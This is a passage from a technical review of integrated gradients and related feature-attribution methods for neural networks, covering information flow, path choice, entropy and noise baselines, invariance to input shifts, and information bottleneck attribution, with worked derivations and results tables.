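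I(X → Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ]

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes this as the mutual information of a channel that maps each setting x to a distribution over Y, with the settings drawn from p(x). Another version of the definition holds a third variable fixed by intervention and averages over its values.

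One of Ay and Polani's examples shows how flow differs from correlation. X and Y both copy a fair coin W, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information, but the flow from X to Y is 0 because setting X has no effect on Y. X and Y always match, so Z is always 0, and W and Z share no information given Y. But if someone sets Y to a fixed value, Y no longer copies W, so W determines Z and the flow from W to Z is 1 bit.

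For a trained classifier, the channel could run from the input to a label sampled from the model's probabilities. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) applies the definition of information flow to factors that generate the input. In its causal model, if one group of factors is held fixed, the flow from the other group to the classifier's output equals their mutual information conditional on the fixed group.

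IG compares one input with one baseline, and α only marks a position on the line between them. It uses neither a distribution over inputs nor a random output, but calculating a flow for the model with log-odds x₁ + x₂² requires both. If each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability and the label is random as described, the flow from both features together is 0.0660 bits. Each feature alone has a flow of 0.0323 bits, or 0.0338 bits with the other held fixed.

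The flow depends on which inputs occur. Squaring does not change 0 or 1, so the model treats the two features identically on all of those inputs, and their flows are equal. IG applied to the probability gives them unequal scores because it evaluates gradients along the path, at points such as (½, ½), where the two features' gradients differ.

The flows also do not add up as IG scores do. Two flows of 0.0323 bits sum to less than the total, and two of 0.0338 bits sum to more. Counting one feature alone and the other with the first held fixed does give the total here, but each feature's credit then depends on the order. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that Ay and Polani's measure cannot be expected to obey such a chain rule in general. Ay and Polani also warn that information flows, unlike flows of matter, are not additive. A measure of information flow may well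 lack completeness, then, which is IG's most attractive property.

IG and interventional flow both depend on inputs that never occur. Ay and Polani describe two mechanisms with identical observable behaviour. X and Y again copy the same coin. In one mechanism, Z always copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and Y agree, and would be random if they differed. With Y held fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first case and 0.31 bits in the second. Similarly, two classifiers can agree on every real image and still have different IG scores, because they may differ on inputs between those images and the baseline.

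Janzing and colleagues criticize this definition using a variable Y that records whether two coins, X and Z, differ. If the coins are fair and independent, setting X alone leaves Y at fifty-fifty, so the flow from X to Y is 0 even though Y depends on X. Holding Z fixed solves that case but fails when X is a near-perfect copy of Z, because X then hardly varies once Z is fixed. They instead propose cutting the link from X to Y, feeding the open end with an independent copy of X, and measuring the divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one. This measure also needs a distribution over X, so adopting it would not make IG a flow.

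### Different routes between the same endpoints

Sundararajan and colleagues define a whole family of path methods, of which IG is the straight-line member. For a path γ from the baseline to the input, the score of feature i is

∫₀¹ [ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ ] × γᵢ′(α) dα

Changing the path between the same endpoints can shift credit between features but cannot change the total. In the model above, entropy falls by 0.328 nats on every path. If x₁ goes from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, x₁ gets 0.111 nats of that fall and x₂ gets 0.217. If x₂ goes first, the scores swap. The straight path gives x₁ 0.143 and x₂ 0.185. Averaging the scores from the two orders gives each feature its Shapley value of 0.164, provided missing features take their baseline values.

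The log-odds scores, by contrast, are 1 and 1 on every path. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) show that the path makes no difference if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, such as x₁ + x₂². Otherwise, changing the path moves credit between features that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. With two features, the amount of credit moved equals the integral of ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between the old and new paths. For F = x₁x₂, that derivative is 1 everywhere. The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the path that changes x₁ first enclose an area of ½, so switching from the diagonal to the other path changes the scores from (½, ½) to (0, 1).

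Entropy is a nonlinear function of the log-odds, so it creates interactions between inputs even where the log-odds have none. In this model, the scores that measure information about the label therefore depend on the path. Anyone who says how many nats came from x₁ must justify the choice of path as well as the baseline.

The shape of the path also determines which features can receive credit. Kavak and Wachinger note that if every feature moves steadily from its baseline value to its final value, a pixel with the same value at both ends scores zero. On an unrestricted path, such a pixel can leave its starting value and return, and can receive credit for doing so. The speed of travel along the path does not affect the scores.

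### Integrating entropy from a confident baseline

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) does integrate entropy, but its baseline is an image that the model classifies with almost no uncertainty, the opposite of Tan's maximum-entropy baseline. The scores therefore sum to H(x) − H(x′), or approximately H(x), and a positive score means that a pixel makes the model less certain. For one photograph that confuses a cat-and-dog classifier, plain IG on the entropy gives positive scores to a leash and a human hand.

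A maximum-entropy baseline is suited to explaining why a model is confident, and a zero-entropy baseline to explaining why it is not. The scores add up to an amount of entropy in both cases, but the zero-entropy baseline is a clear example of the class the model already favours, not a stand-in for missing information. Its scores therefore show what makes the actual image less clear.

To find this baseline, Perez and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They search the codes for an image that resembles the original and that the classifier assigns to the same class with near certainty. They then draw a straight line between the codes of the two images and decode each point on it, which gives a curved path through realistic images. Along this path, a clear handwritten digit gradually becomes an ambiguous one.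 A short straight segment at the end corrects the reconstruction error.

They compared methods on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and three questions about photographs of faces. In one test, they blurred each image completely, then revealed its pixels, starting with those that should lower the entropy most. The score was the area above the resulting entropy curve, so a higher score is better.

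| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, plain baseline | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.354 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.584 | 0.422 | 0.361 |
| IG, confident baseline | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.600 | 0.396 | 0.325 |
| Generative path, confident baseline | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.737 | 0.429 | 0.433 |

The last two rows use the same kind of baseline, so the difference between them comes mainly from the path. On clothing, most of the improvement over plain IG comes from the baseline and very little from the path. On faces, the path adds more, especially for smiles. A second test, which blurs pixels in the original image and records how much uncertainty disappears, gives similar results. In that test, the straight path does slightly better than the generative one on digits and clothing, and worse on all three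 face tasks.

For each task, Perez and colleagues chose the weakest blur that maximised the entropy of fully blurred images. They report that much stronger blurring lowers the scores of all methods. As in Tan's ablation test, the evaluation measures entropy, and the replacement pixels come from high-entropy images.

They also apply the method to Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. IG can then divide among the pixels either the uncertainty within each version of the network or the disagreement between versions. The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which can be computed for a single fixed input because the weights are random. Dividing it up is the closest that a path integral in this literature comes to Shannon's mutual information for a fixed input. The result shows which pixels make plausible versions of the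 model disagree, not how much information the pixels give about the label.

### Testing the baseline and the path separately

Other researchers have built IG paths with diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn random noise into realistic images. They want to avoid the unnatural inputs on a straight line from a black image. Running such a model backwards from the image gives both a noise baseline and a curved path. Kavak and Wachinger point out that comparisons with ordinary IG therefore change the baseline and the path at once.

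They also show that one popular justification for curved paths leads to straight ones instead. Some of these methods aim for optimal transport, which moves one probability distribution onto another with the least total movement. If movement is measured by squared Euclidean distance, each point in the exact solution travels in a straight line. An exact optimal-transport path therefore gives ordinary IG scores from whichever baseline the transport assigns to the image, and any benefit must come from that assignment.

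Their experiments covered three image datasets and two classifiers, with nine measures of quality. They first kept each generator's baselines and replaced its curved paths with straight lines. For the diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the flow-matching model, whose paths were already straighter, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, and the other 25 showed no significant difference. They then shuffled the baselines, so that each image received one generated for another image. If the pairing mattered, shuffling should have worsened the results, but it improved them in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in 7.

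Finally, they removed the generator and used a straight line to the image from Gaussian noise, limited to the valid range of pixel values. This did better than the full diffusion method in 40 of 48 comparisons and was never significantly worse. It did better than the flow-matching method in 23 comparisons and worse in 5. One of the nine measures tracks the predicted probability as pixels are removed, highest-scoring first, so a lower area under the curve is better. The average area was 0.264 for IG with a black baseline, 0.136 for the flow-matching method and 0.127 for a single noise baseline. Averaging over 16 noise baselines lowered it to 0.090, the best of the 15 methods tested. With equal computation, averaging over 16 paths from a single noise baseline gave 0.099.

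In these results, replacing the path often made no detectable difference or improved the scores, which makes it hard to argue that information accumulates along one privileged path. They do not refute Perez and colleagues, whose improvement on faces came from a variational autoencoder, a type of generator that Kavak and Wachinger did not test. Kavak and Wachinger also integrate the raw class score, whereas Perez and colleagues integrate entropy. Entropy adds interactions of its own, so the path may matter more for it.

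### A path that narrows a distribution

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, add a distribution over inputs to the path itself. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts from a broad distribution of possible inputs and gradually narrows it around the input x to be explained. At each stage, the output is the model's average response to inputs z drawn from the current distribution q:

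G = E[f(z)], with z drawn from q

For images, every colour channel of every pixel has an independent normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². In standardised pixel units, the path starts at μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 and ends at μᵢ = xᵢ and σᵢ = 0.25. With ℓᵢ = log σᵢ², the score of a channel is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ (∂G/∂μᵢ)(dμᵢ/dt) + (∂G/∂ℓᵢ)(dℓᵢ/dt) ] dt

One term measures the effect of moving the mean, and the other measures the effect of reducing the variance. For example, a model with a single feature and f(z) = z² has an average response of μ² + σ². If the actual value is x = 0, IG from a baseline of 0 gives a score of 0 because the input equals the baseline. Reveal-IG gives 0.0625 − 1 = −0.9375, because finding out that the value is close to 0 lowers the expected output. Reveal-IG can therefore give a nonzero score to a feature with an ordinary value, which IG cannot do when that value is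 the baseline.

Despite the method's name, Reveal-IG's scores measure how the model's output responds to information about the input, not the amount of that information in bits. For images they are changes in the expected class score, and for tables of data they are changes in the expected prediction. Entropy measures how much about the input has been revealed. For tables, Murphy and Shrestha narrow the distributions so that each feature loses the same fraction of its initial entropy at every step, going from 99 per cent of it to 5 per cent. For images, reducing σ from 1 to 0.25 lowers the entropy of every colour channel by log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A pixel in the dog's face and a pixel in the background therefore both reveal 2 bits per channel, whatever their scores.

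Replacing G with the entropy of the model's average prediction would give a result in bits. The total would be the drop in entropy from an average input to the actual one, similar to one of the single-stimulus measures from neuroscience. It would still depend on the starting distribution, which treats pixels as independent and therefore produces noise rather than natural images.

Murphy and Shrestha first tested the method on functions of two variables, where they could plot the scores at every point. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle centred on the origin and recorded the scores at the fixed point (1, 1). The IG scores changed considerably when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline, even though it was far from the point. The effect was weaker for Reveal-IG, because its early distributions are so broad that the bump has little influence on the average.

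In a related pattern across 100 photographs, IG accumulated most of its attribution early in the path, far from the image under study, while Reveal-IG accumulated most of its attribution late.

The main test used two classifiers and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure for both classifiers. Its lead was largest on measures that use the sign of the scores. On one of these, which reveals or removes the pixels with the most positive scores first, Reveal-IG reached 0.234 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, compared with 0.104 for the best competitor and 0.076 for IG. Another measure is the correlation between the summed scores of a random set of pixels and the change in the class score when those pixels are removed. Reveal-IG again had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.080, so the scores predict very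 little about the effect of removing random pixels. When the ranking ignored signs, a method that gradually sharpens a blurred image did about as well as Reveal-IG on ResNet-50. On all three tabular datasets, an approximation of Shapley values was slightly better than Reveal-IG at predicting the direction of change.

Murphy and Shrestha also varied the final width of the distribution on ResNet-50. The second column below adds the corresponding fall in entropy, log₂(1/σ).

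| Final σ | Bits revealed per channel | Positive-pixel test | Correlation for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 8 | 0.124 | 0.035 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.194 | 0.070 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.217 | 0.075 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.234 | 0.080 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.227 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.054 |

The top row has the worst results, although it should have the best if revealing information were what made the explanations good. In the bottom row, the distribution moves without narrowing, yet the results still exceed those of every competing method on both measures. Averaging the model's response over noisy inputs appears to matter more than the number of bits revealed. The drawback of averaging is that the scores then sum to a change in the model's average response to noisy copies of the image, rather than in its response to the image itself.

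## Why some explanations survive a constant shift of the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) introduced input invariance in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* and found that some integrated gradients (IG) explanations stay the same when a constant is added to every pixel but change when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. A short derivation shows that this difference depends on whether the baseline moves with the data, not on the shape of the network's entropy curve, as Tan claims.

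### The shift experiments

Each neuron in the first layer of a network computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant called the bias. Adding a fixed image m to every input raises the weighted sum by w·m, and subtracting w·m from the bias cancels the change:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The later layers then receive the same values as before, so the predictions do not change. The weights are also the same, so the gradient at x + m in the new network equals the gradient at x in the old one.

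Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and built a second network by correcting the first network's biases for the shift. Both networks classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. A method satisfies input invariance in this test if it produces identical heatmaps for the two networks.

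Raw gradients passed the constant-shift test, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, two methods designed to isolate the input patterns that activate a network's neurons. Kindermans and colleagues warn that these methods can give different explanations for networks that have different weights but make identical predictions. This warning is too strong for raw gradients, because two networks that compute the same function also have the same gradients.

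Methods that divide the output score among the pixels had mixed results. Besides the uniform shift, Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered image and a hand-drawn cat.

| Method | Same constant on every pixel | Checkered image | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| IG, zero baseline | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| IG, black baseline | Same | Changed | Changed |
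| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero reference | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | Same | Same | Same |

Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score backwards through the layers, using a reference point for each neuron. With zero as the reference, it is equivalent to a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. PatternAttribution derives the reference from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output, which stays the same when a constant is added to the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which averages another method's scores over noisy copies of the input, and found that it passed exactly when that method did.

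The two IG baselines differ because "black" in this experiment means a plain image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value drops from 0 to −1 when the data is shifted, so the baseline is black for both networks. A baseline of zeros is black for the first network but white for the second. Neither baseline works under the checkered shift, because the shift turns a black image into a checkered one and both baselines are still plain.

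To produce the cat, Kindermans and colleagues chose the heatmap they wanted for one particular digit and worked backwards. If s is the desired heatmap, the required shift is

mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂f/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by xᵢ + mᵢ, which gives exactly sᵢ. The shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat still appeared in every heatmap, including those from IG with both baselines, except PatternAttribution's, although the formula was designed only for gradient times input.

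### Tan's entropy curve

Tan repeated the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5 and with a cross-shaped shift, which adds 0.5 only to the pixels of a cross. Tan considered it unfair to shift the digits but not the zero baseline, and therefore shifted both. With this change, the zero baseline gave the same explanation before and after the uniform shift, but according to Tan, the explanation still changed after the cross-shaped shift.

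Tan's explanation uses a plot of output entropy for plain images, in which every pixel has the same value. A uniform shift by A slides the whole curve sideways:

H₂(x) = H₁(x − A)

According to Tan, IG integrates gradients along a segment from an uninformative, high-entropy starting point to the input. A uniform shift moves both ends of this segment by A, so the integral stays the same. The cross-shaped shift distorts the curve, and Tan finds no matching segment in it. Tan concludes that the network has become an entirely new model, whose explanations cannot match the old ones with any baseline.

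### IG after an arbitrary shift

Write IGᵢ(x; x′, f) for the score of feature i when IG explains model f at input x from baseline x′. Correcting the biases gives a second model, f₂(x) = f₁(x − m). Suppose that the input and the baseline both move by m. The straight path between them then consists of the points

x′ + m + α(x − x′)

At each of these points, f₂ subtracts m and returns the value of f₁ at x′ + α(x − x′), which is the corresponding point on the old path. The same is true of all neighbouring points, so the partial derivatives are equal as well. The factor in front of the integral is also the same, because m cancels from the difference between input and baseline. Therefore

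IGᵢ(x + m; x′ + m, f₂) = IGᵢ(x; x′, f₁)

The argument holds for any m, such as a constant or an image of a cross or a cat. It also holds when a program replaces the integral with a sum of 100 steps, because the two sums agree term by term.

If the baseline stays at x′ while the data moves, the same reasoning gives

IGᵢ(x + m; x′, f₂) = IGᵢ(x; x′ − m, f₁)

Leaving the baseline unchanged in the second network is therefore equivalent to shifting the first network's baseline by −m, which explains each IG failure in the table. With m = −1, a baseline of zeros in the second network corresponds to a baseline of ones in the first, which is a white image. When the shift is the cat image, a plain baseline corresponds to one that contains the cat in negative. IG scores depend on the difference between the input and the baseline, so the cat appears in the heatmap.

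Take f₁ = x₁x₂ with the input (1, 2), the baseline (0, 0) and the shift m = (1, 0). The scores before the shift are (1, 1), as in the earlier example with this function. The shifted model is f₂ = (x₁ − 1)x₂ and its input is (2, 2). If the baseline stays at (0, 0), the path is (2α, 2α) and

IG₁ = 2 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 2 and IG₂ = 2 × ∫₀¹ (2α − 1) dα = 0

If the baseline moves to (1, 0), the path is (1 + α, 2α) and

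IG₁ = 1 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1 and IG₂ = 2 × ∫₀¹ α dα = 1

The shift changes only the first feature, and shifting the baseline in the same way restores the original scores. The scores sum to 2 in all three cases, so checking completeness would not reveal that someone had forgotten to shift the baseline.

### Why the curve changes shape

Tan's equation for the entropy is correct and holds more widely than Tan assumes. If an image m replaces the number A, the equation becomes H₂(x) = H₁(x − m), which is true for every input and every shift. The curve still changes shape when m is a cross because the plot includes only plain images, which form a single line through the space of all images. Subtracting a constant from a plain image gives another plain image, but subtracting a cross gives an image that was not on the original plot, so the new curve shows the entropy of different images.

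The example shows this if x₁x₂ is the log-odds of a two-class model. A plain image is a point (c, c). Before the shift, its log-odds are c², and the entropy has a single peak of 1 bit at c = 0. After the shift by (1, 0), its log-odds are c² − c, and the entropy has two peaks of 1 bit, at c = 0 and c = 1, with a shallow dip to 0.989 bits between them. Moving one curve sideways cannot produce the other, yet IG gives (1, 1) in both models when the baseline moves.

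The segment that Tan could not find still exists, but off the plot. IG's path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 2) before the shift and from (1, 0) to (2, 2) after it. On both paths, the log-odds are 2α² and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. Even in the uniform case, IG's path to a digit differs from the bold segments in Tan's plot, because a digit is not a plain image and a straight path to it from a plain baseline leaves the plotted line immediately.

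Matching entropy curves would not guarantee matching explanations either. Suppose one model has log-odds x₁ and another has log-odds x₂. They have the same entropy for every plain image, including those along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But IG applied to the log-odds gives (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. The explanations can differ because IG uses a separate derivative for each pixel, and the entropy at a point, a single number for the whole image, doesn't determine those derivatives.

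The derivation does not use entropy. A network that predicts house prices has no class probabilities and therefore no output entropy in this sense, but its IG scores stay the same under a shift in the same way. Entropy is one of many quantities that move with the model, and this does not cause the scores to stay the same.

### What could explain the reported failure

The derivation requires the second network to compute f₁(x − m) and the baseline to move by the same m as the data. If Tan met both conditions, the cross-shaped result conflicts with the derivation. The paper states that the zero baseline received "an identical shift", which could mean the cross itself or only its amplitude of 0.5 applied to every pixel. In the example, the second reading would move the baseline to (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), and IG would give (1.5, 0.5).

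Another possibility is an error in the biases. The paper describes shifting the instances and the first-layer parameters by the same offset, but the correct change to a neuron's bias is −w·m, which depends on its weights. Correcting the biases in the example as though both features had moved by 1 would give the model (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). Its output at (2, 2) would be 1 instead of 2, so it would no longer be equivalent to the original model.

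Whether a network can cancel the shift also depends on its layers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own bias, which can cancel any shift exactly. The digit network of Kindermans and colleagues is fully connected, although their paper calls it convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and normally uses one bias for all positions. A cross-shaped shift requires one correction where the filter overlaps the cross and another where it does not, so a shared bias generally cannot cancel it.

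In a convolutional network, a bias change that cancels a uniform shift in the interior of an image can fail at the borders. Many such networks surround the image with a ring of zeros, called padding, so that the filter can be centred on the outermost pixels, and these zeros stay the same when the image is shifted. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has nine equal weights w and every pixel rises by A. The correct bias change is −9Aw in the interior, but −6Aw at an edge, where the filter covers only six real pixels, and −4Aw at a corner, where it covers four. For a 28 × 28 digit, this affects 108 of the 784 positions. Padding with A instead of zero solves the problem for uniform shifts. For arbitrary shifts, it is safer to leave the biases unchanged and subtract m from the image before the first layer, since the new network then computes f₁(x − m) by construction.

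Tan trained networks of both types, but the description of the cross-shaped test does not specify which one was used or include a comparison of the network's outputs before and after that shift. This simple comparison would narrow down the cause. If the outputs differ, the second network is not equivalent to the first. If they agree for all inputs and the baseline carried the same cross as the digits, the heatmaps must agree up to rounding error. The distorted entropy curve does not help identify the cause, because it would appear even if Tan had made every adjustment correctly.

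### Baselines that move with the model

Entropy is useful because it supplies a baseline that moves with the shift without anyone having to know m. If x* is the only input at which the first network's entropy is highest, then H₂(x) = H₁(x − m) implies that x* + m is the only such input for the second network. If a search finds the maximum in each network, the two baselines will therefore differ by m, and IG will give the same scores. This works for shifts shaped like crosses and checkerboards as well as for uniform ones. Tan's proposed baseline can therefore survive a non-uniform shift, contrary to Tan's conclusion that every baseline fails after one.

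The guarantee requires a single maximum, which the model with log-odds x₁x₂ lacks. The point (0, 0) is a valid maximum-entropy baseline before and after the shift, and a search that returned it both times would give attributions of (1, 1) and then (2, 0). When there are several maxima, gradient ascent that starts from the same numerical image in both networks may reach maxima that do not correspond. If the starting image and any limits on pixel values are also shifted by m, the second search repeats every step of the first.

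Tan's simpler version, which considers only plain images, loses the guarantee for non-uniform shifts. In the shifted example it can choose (0, 0) or (1, 1), which lead to scores of (2, 0) or (1.5, 0.5), but it cannot choose (1, 0). The derivation allows a similar check of other common baselines:

| Baseline | Moves with a uniform shift | Moves with a non-uniform shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | No | No |
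| Lowest pixel value in the dataset | Yes | No |
| Blurred copy of the input | Yes, apart from edge effects | Generally no |
| Average training image | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum entropy, plain images only | Yes, if unique | Generally no |
| Maximum entropy, any image | Yes, if unique | Yes, if unique |

The average training image passes both tests without reference to information, so invariance to shifts is no reason to prefer the maximum-entropy image. The two differ when the re-encoding is nonlinear. If every non-negative pixel value is squared and the model is adjusted to compensate, each image keeps its entropy, so the new maximum-entropy image is the square of the old one. This does not hold for the average image, because squaring pixel values before averaging them gives a different result from squaring their average.

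The derivation also weakens one piece of evidence for the entropy hypothesis. In Tan's digit experiments, the best plain baselines moved when the entropy peak was far from zero. But one of the two networks with such a peak was a copy of the original fully connected network with its input shifted uniformly by A. IG from a plain baseline c in the original equals IG from c + A in the copy. If the reference explanation had stayed the same, the best baseline for each digit would have moved by exactly A, whatever had made it best. The result is therefore evidence against a preference for the number zero, but not against a preference for a particular shade of grey. The reference probably did change, because it came from a vote across methods that included gradient times input and several forms of relevance propagation. That may be why the best baselines followed the new peak only loosely. The second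 network had a different, convolutional architecture, so this criticism does not apply to it.

### Units, zero points and nonlinear scales

The result for shifts is a special case of a property that was known before IG existed. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, apply it to the problem of dividing a change in some quantity, such as a firm's spending, among the variables behind it. Affine scale invariance requires that neither the units of a variable nor its zero point affect the attribution. In the notation of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, let T replace one feature xᵢ with cxᵢ + d, where c is not 0. An attribution method A must then satisfy

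A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

where F∘T⁻¹ is the model that first converts the feature back to its old scale. The usual example is temperature, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use to argue that a feature should receive the same score in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 for each degree Celsius and a patient has a temperature of 39 °C. From a baseline of 37 °C, IG gives the temperature a score of 0.2. In Fahrenheit, the temperature is 102.2, the baseline is 98.6 and the score is still 0.2. A baseline of "zero" has no such stability. It gives 3.9 in Celsius and 5.7 in Fahrenheit, because 0 °F is about −18 °C.

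IG satisfies the axiom because multiplying a feature by c multiplies its distance from the baseline by c and divides the derivative by c, so the two changes cancel. Sun and Sundararajan prove the property for a wider class of path methods, which includes the Aumann–Shapley method, the economic rule on which Sundararajan and colleagues later based IG. The axiom covers every non-uniform shift because it can be applied to each feature in turn with a different shift. Raw gradients pass the shift test of Kindermans and colleagues but fail this broader axiom because a change of units rescales them.

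Affine scale invariance also helps to single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that it forces a path method to use the same shape of path for every input and baseline, apart from stretching. They prove that IG is the only method that follows a single path, moves each feature in only one direction, treats interchangeable features alike and satisfies affine scale invariance. An earlier argument used the axiom to claim uniqueness for path methods in general. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), that argument failed because it borrowed cost-sharing theorems that assume the function never decreases and attributions are never negative. Neural networks generally meet neither assumption.

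Nonlinear changes of scale are different. Suppose an analyst records u = x₁² instead of x₁, where x₁ is never negative. The model x₁x₂ becomes √u × x₂, and the input (1, 2) keeps the same numbers because 1² = 1. The baseline is still (0, 0). On the straight path u = α and x₂ = 2α, the scores are

IG₁ = 1 × ∫₀¹ √α dα = 2/3 and IG₂ = 2 × ∫₀¹ √α dα = 4/3

The scores were (1, 1) before, and neither the predictions nor the meaning of the baseline has changed. The scores differ because the path has changed. A straight line in u and x₂ is a curve in x₁ and x₂, along which x₁ equals √α. Converting a measurement to a logarithmic scale, a routine step in data analysis, can have the same effect.

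Sundararajan and Najmi use the name Baseline Shapley for the Shapley value with missing features set to their baseline values. This method does not have this problem. A one-to-one re-encoding of each feature preserves the output at every combination of actual and baseline values, so Baseline Shapley gives (1, 1) for both versions of the example. Mutual information also does not change under one-to-one re-encodings. IG's sensitivity to them is therefore a greater obstacle to treating its scores as amounts of information than any effect of a constant shift.

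### Whether the question has changed

Kindermans and colleagues regard the changed heatmaps as evidence that attribution methods are unreliable. A defender of IG can reply that both heatmaps can be correct, because each compares the digit with a different page. Sarpong and Commey ask "Compared to what?" of every baseline, and a baseline of zeros is a black page in one network and a white page in the other. The pixels that distinguish a digit from a black page need not be those that distinguish it from a white page.

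This defence works for the IG formula but not for the way people often use it. If a program always uses zeros as the baseline, a colleague who changes the pixel scale also changes which image the input is compared with, and neither the predictions nor the completeness check reveals this. People can notice a cat in the heatmap of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice the equivalent in a model of speech or text. They suggest normalising the data to cancel the shift but warn that this would not protect against every transformation.

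Affine scale invariance concerns only the attribution formula and assumes that the baseline moves with the input. Input invariance, as Kindermans and colleagues tested it, also covers the rule that produces the baseline. IG satisfies affine scale invariance for every shift, but whether it satisfies input invariance depends on that rule.

Neither requirement determines which baseline is right. A black page, a white page and a drawing of a cat all give reproducible scores if they move with the data. The choice is harder inside a network, where the features are hidden-layer activations, which lack the familiar meaning of pixels. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends IG for this purpose, treats choosing a baseline as choosing the origin of the coordinates. Zero is one candidate and the average activation over a dataset is another. The average moves with any shift, but a layer's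 average activation often differs from the activation that the previous layer's average would produce, so the attributions from one layer to the next no longer add up. Apollo Research had not found a principled way to choose a baseline.

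## Measuring information by adding noise

Replacing activations inside a network with random noise removes the need to choose a single baseline value. It also makes it possible to measure information in bits. Without noise, the mutual information between an input and a network's activations is usually either infinite or the same for almost every setting of the weights.

### Why a network without noise gives no useful number

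An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a hidden unit computes t as a strictly increasing function of x. Then t determines x exactly. The first n binary digits of x amount to n bits, so t carries at least n bits about x for every n. The mutual information between x and t is therefore infinite, whether or not the unit helps with the task.

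Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the mutual information between a continuous input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the units use a sigmoid, tanh or leaky ReLU function. Ordinary ReLU units are an exception because they can discard information by turning every negative value into 0.

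With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information is finite but no more useful. If 1,000 different images are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Any layer that gives each image its own pattern of activations has that much mutual information with the input, even in an untrained network. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore calls the quantity vacuous for almost all network parameters.

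One remedy is to round the activations into bins, but *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes that the result then depends on the size of the bins. Another is to add continuous noise, which Amjad and Geiger show is enough to make the mutual information finite. For an activation with a normal distribution of variance 1 and independent normal noise of variance s², it is

I = ½ log₂(1 + 1/s²)

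This gives 3.33 bits for s = 0.1 and 6.64 bits for s = 0.01. The network is the same in both cases, so the number of bits depends on both the network and the noise.

### Information Bottleneck Attribution

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attribution method called Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA). IBA adds noise to one hidden layer of a trained network and searches for the most noise the layer can take while the network still gives the right answer. Activations that must stay low in noise to preserve the answer receive high scores.

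The procedure begins with a pass over many images to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every activation in the chosen layer. For the image to be explained, let R be the layer's actual activations. IBA replaces them with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is normal noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it replaces. Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 it passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains.

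The next step is to measure how much Z still reveals about R. The mutual information is the average divergence of P(Z|R), the distribution of Z for a given R, from P(Z), its distribution over all images. Nobody can calculate P(Z) exactly, because that would require integrating over every pattern of activations the layer can produce. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution Q(Z), in which every activation is independent and normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm gives

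I(R; Z) = E[D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))] − D(P(Z)‖Q(Z))

where E is the average over R. The last term is a divergence, so it is never negative. The average in front of it is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information. IBA uses this bound as its information loss, L_I, and minimises

L = L_CE + β L_I

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the noisy network gives the target class a high probability, and β sets how heavily the loss penalizes information.

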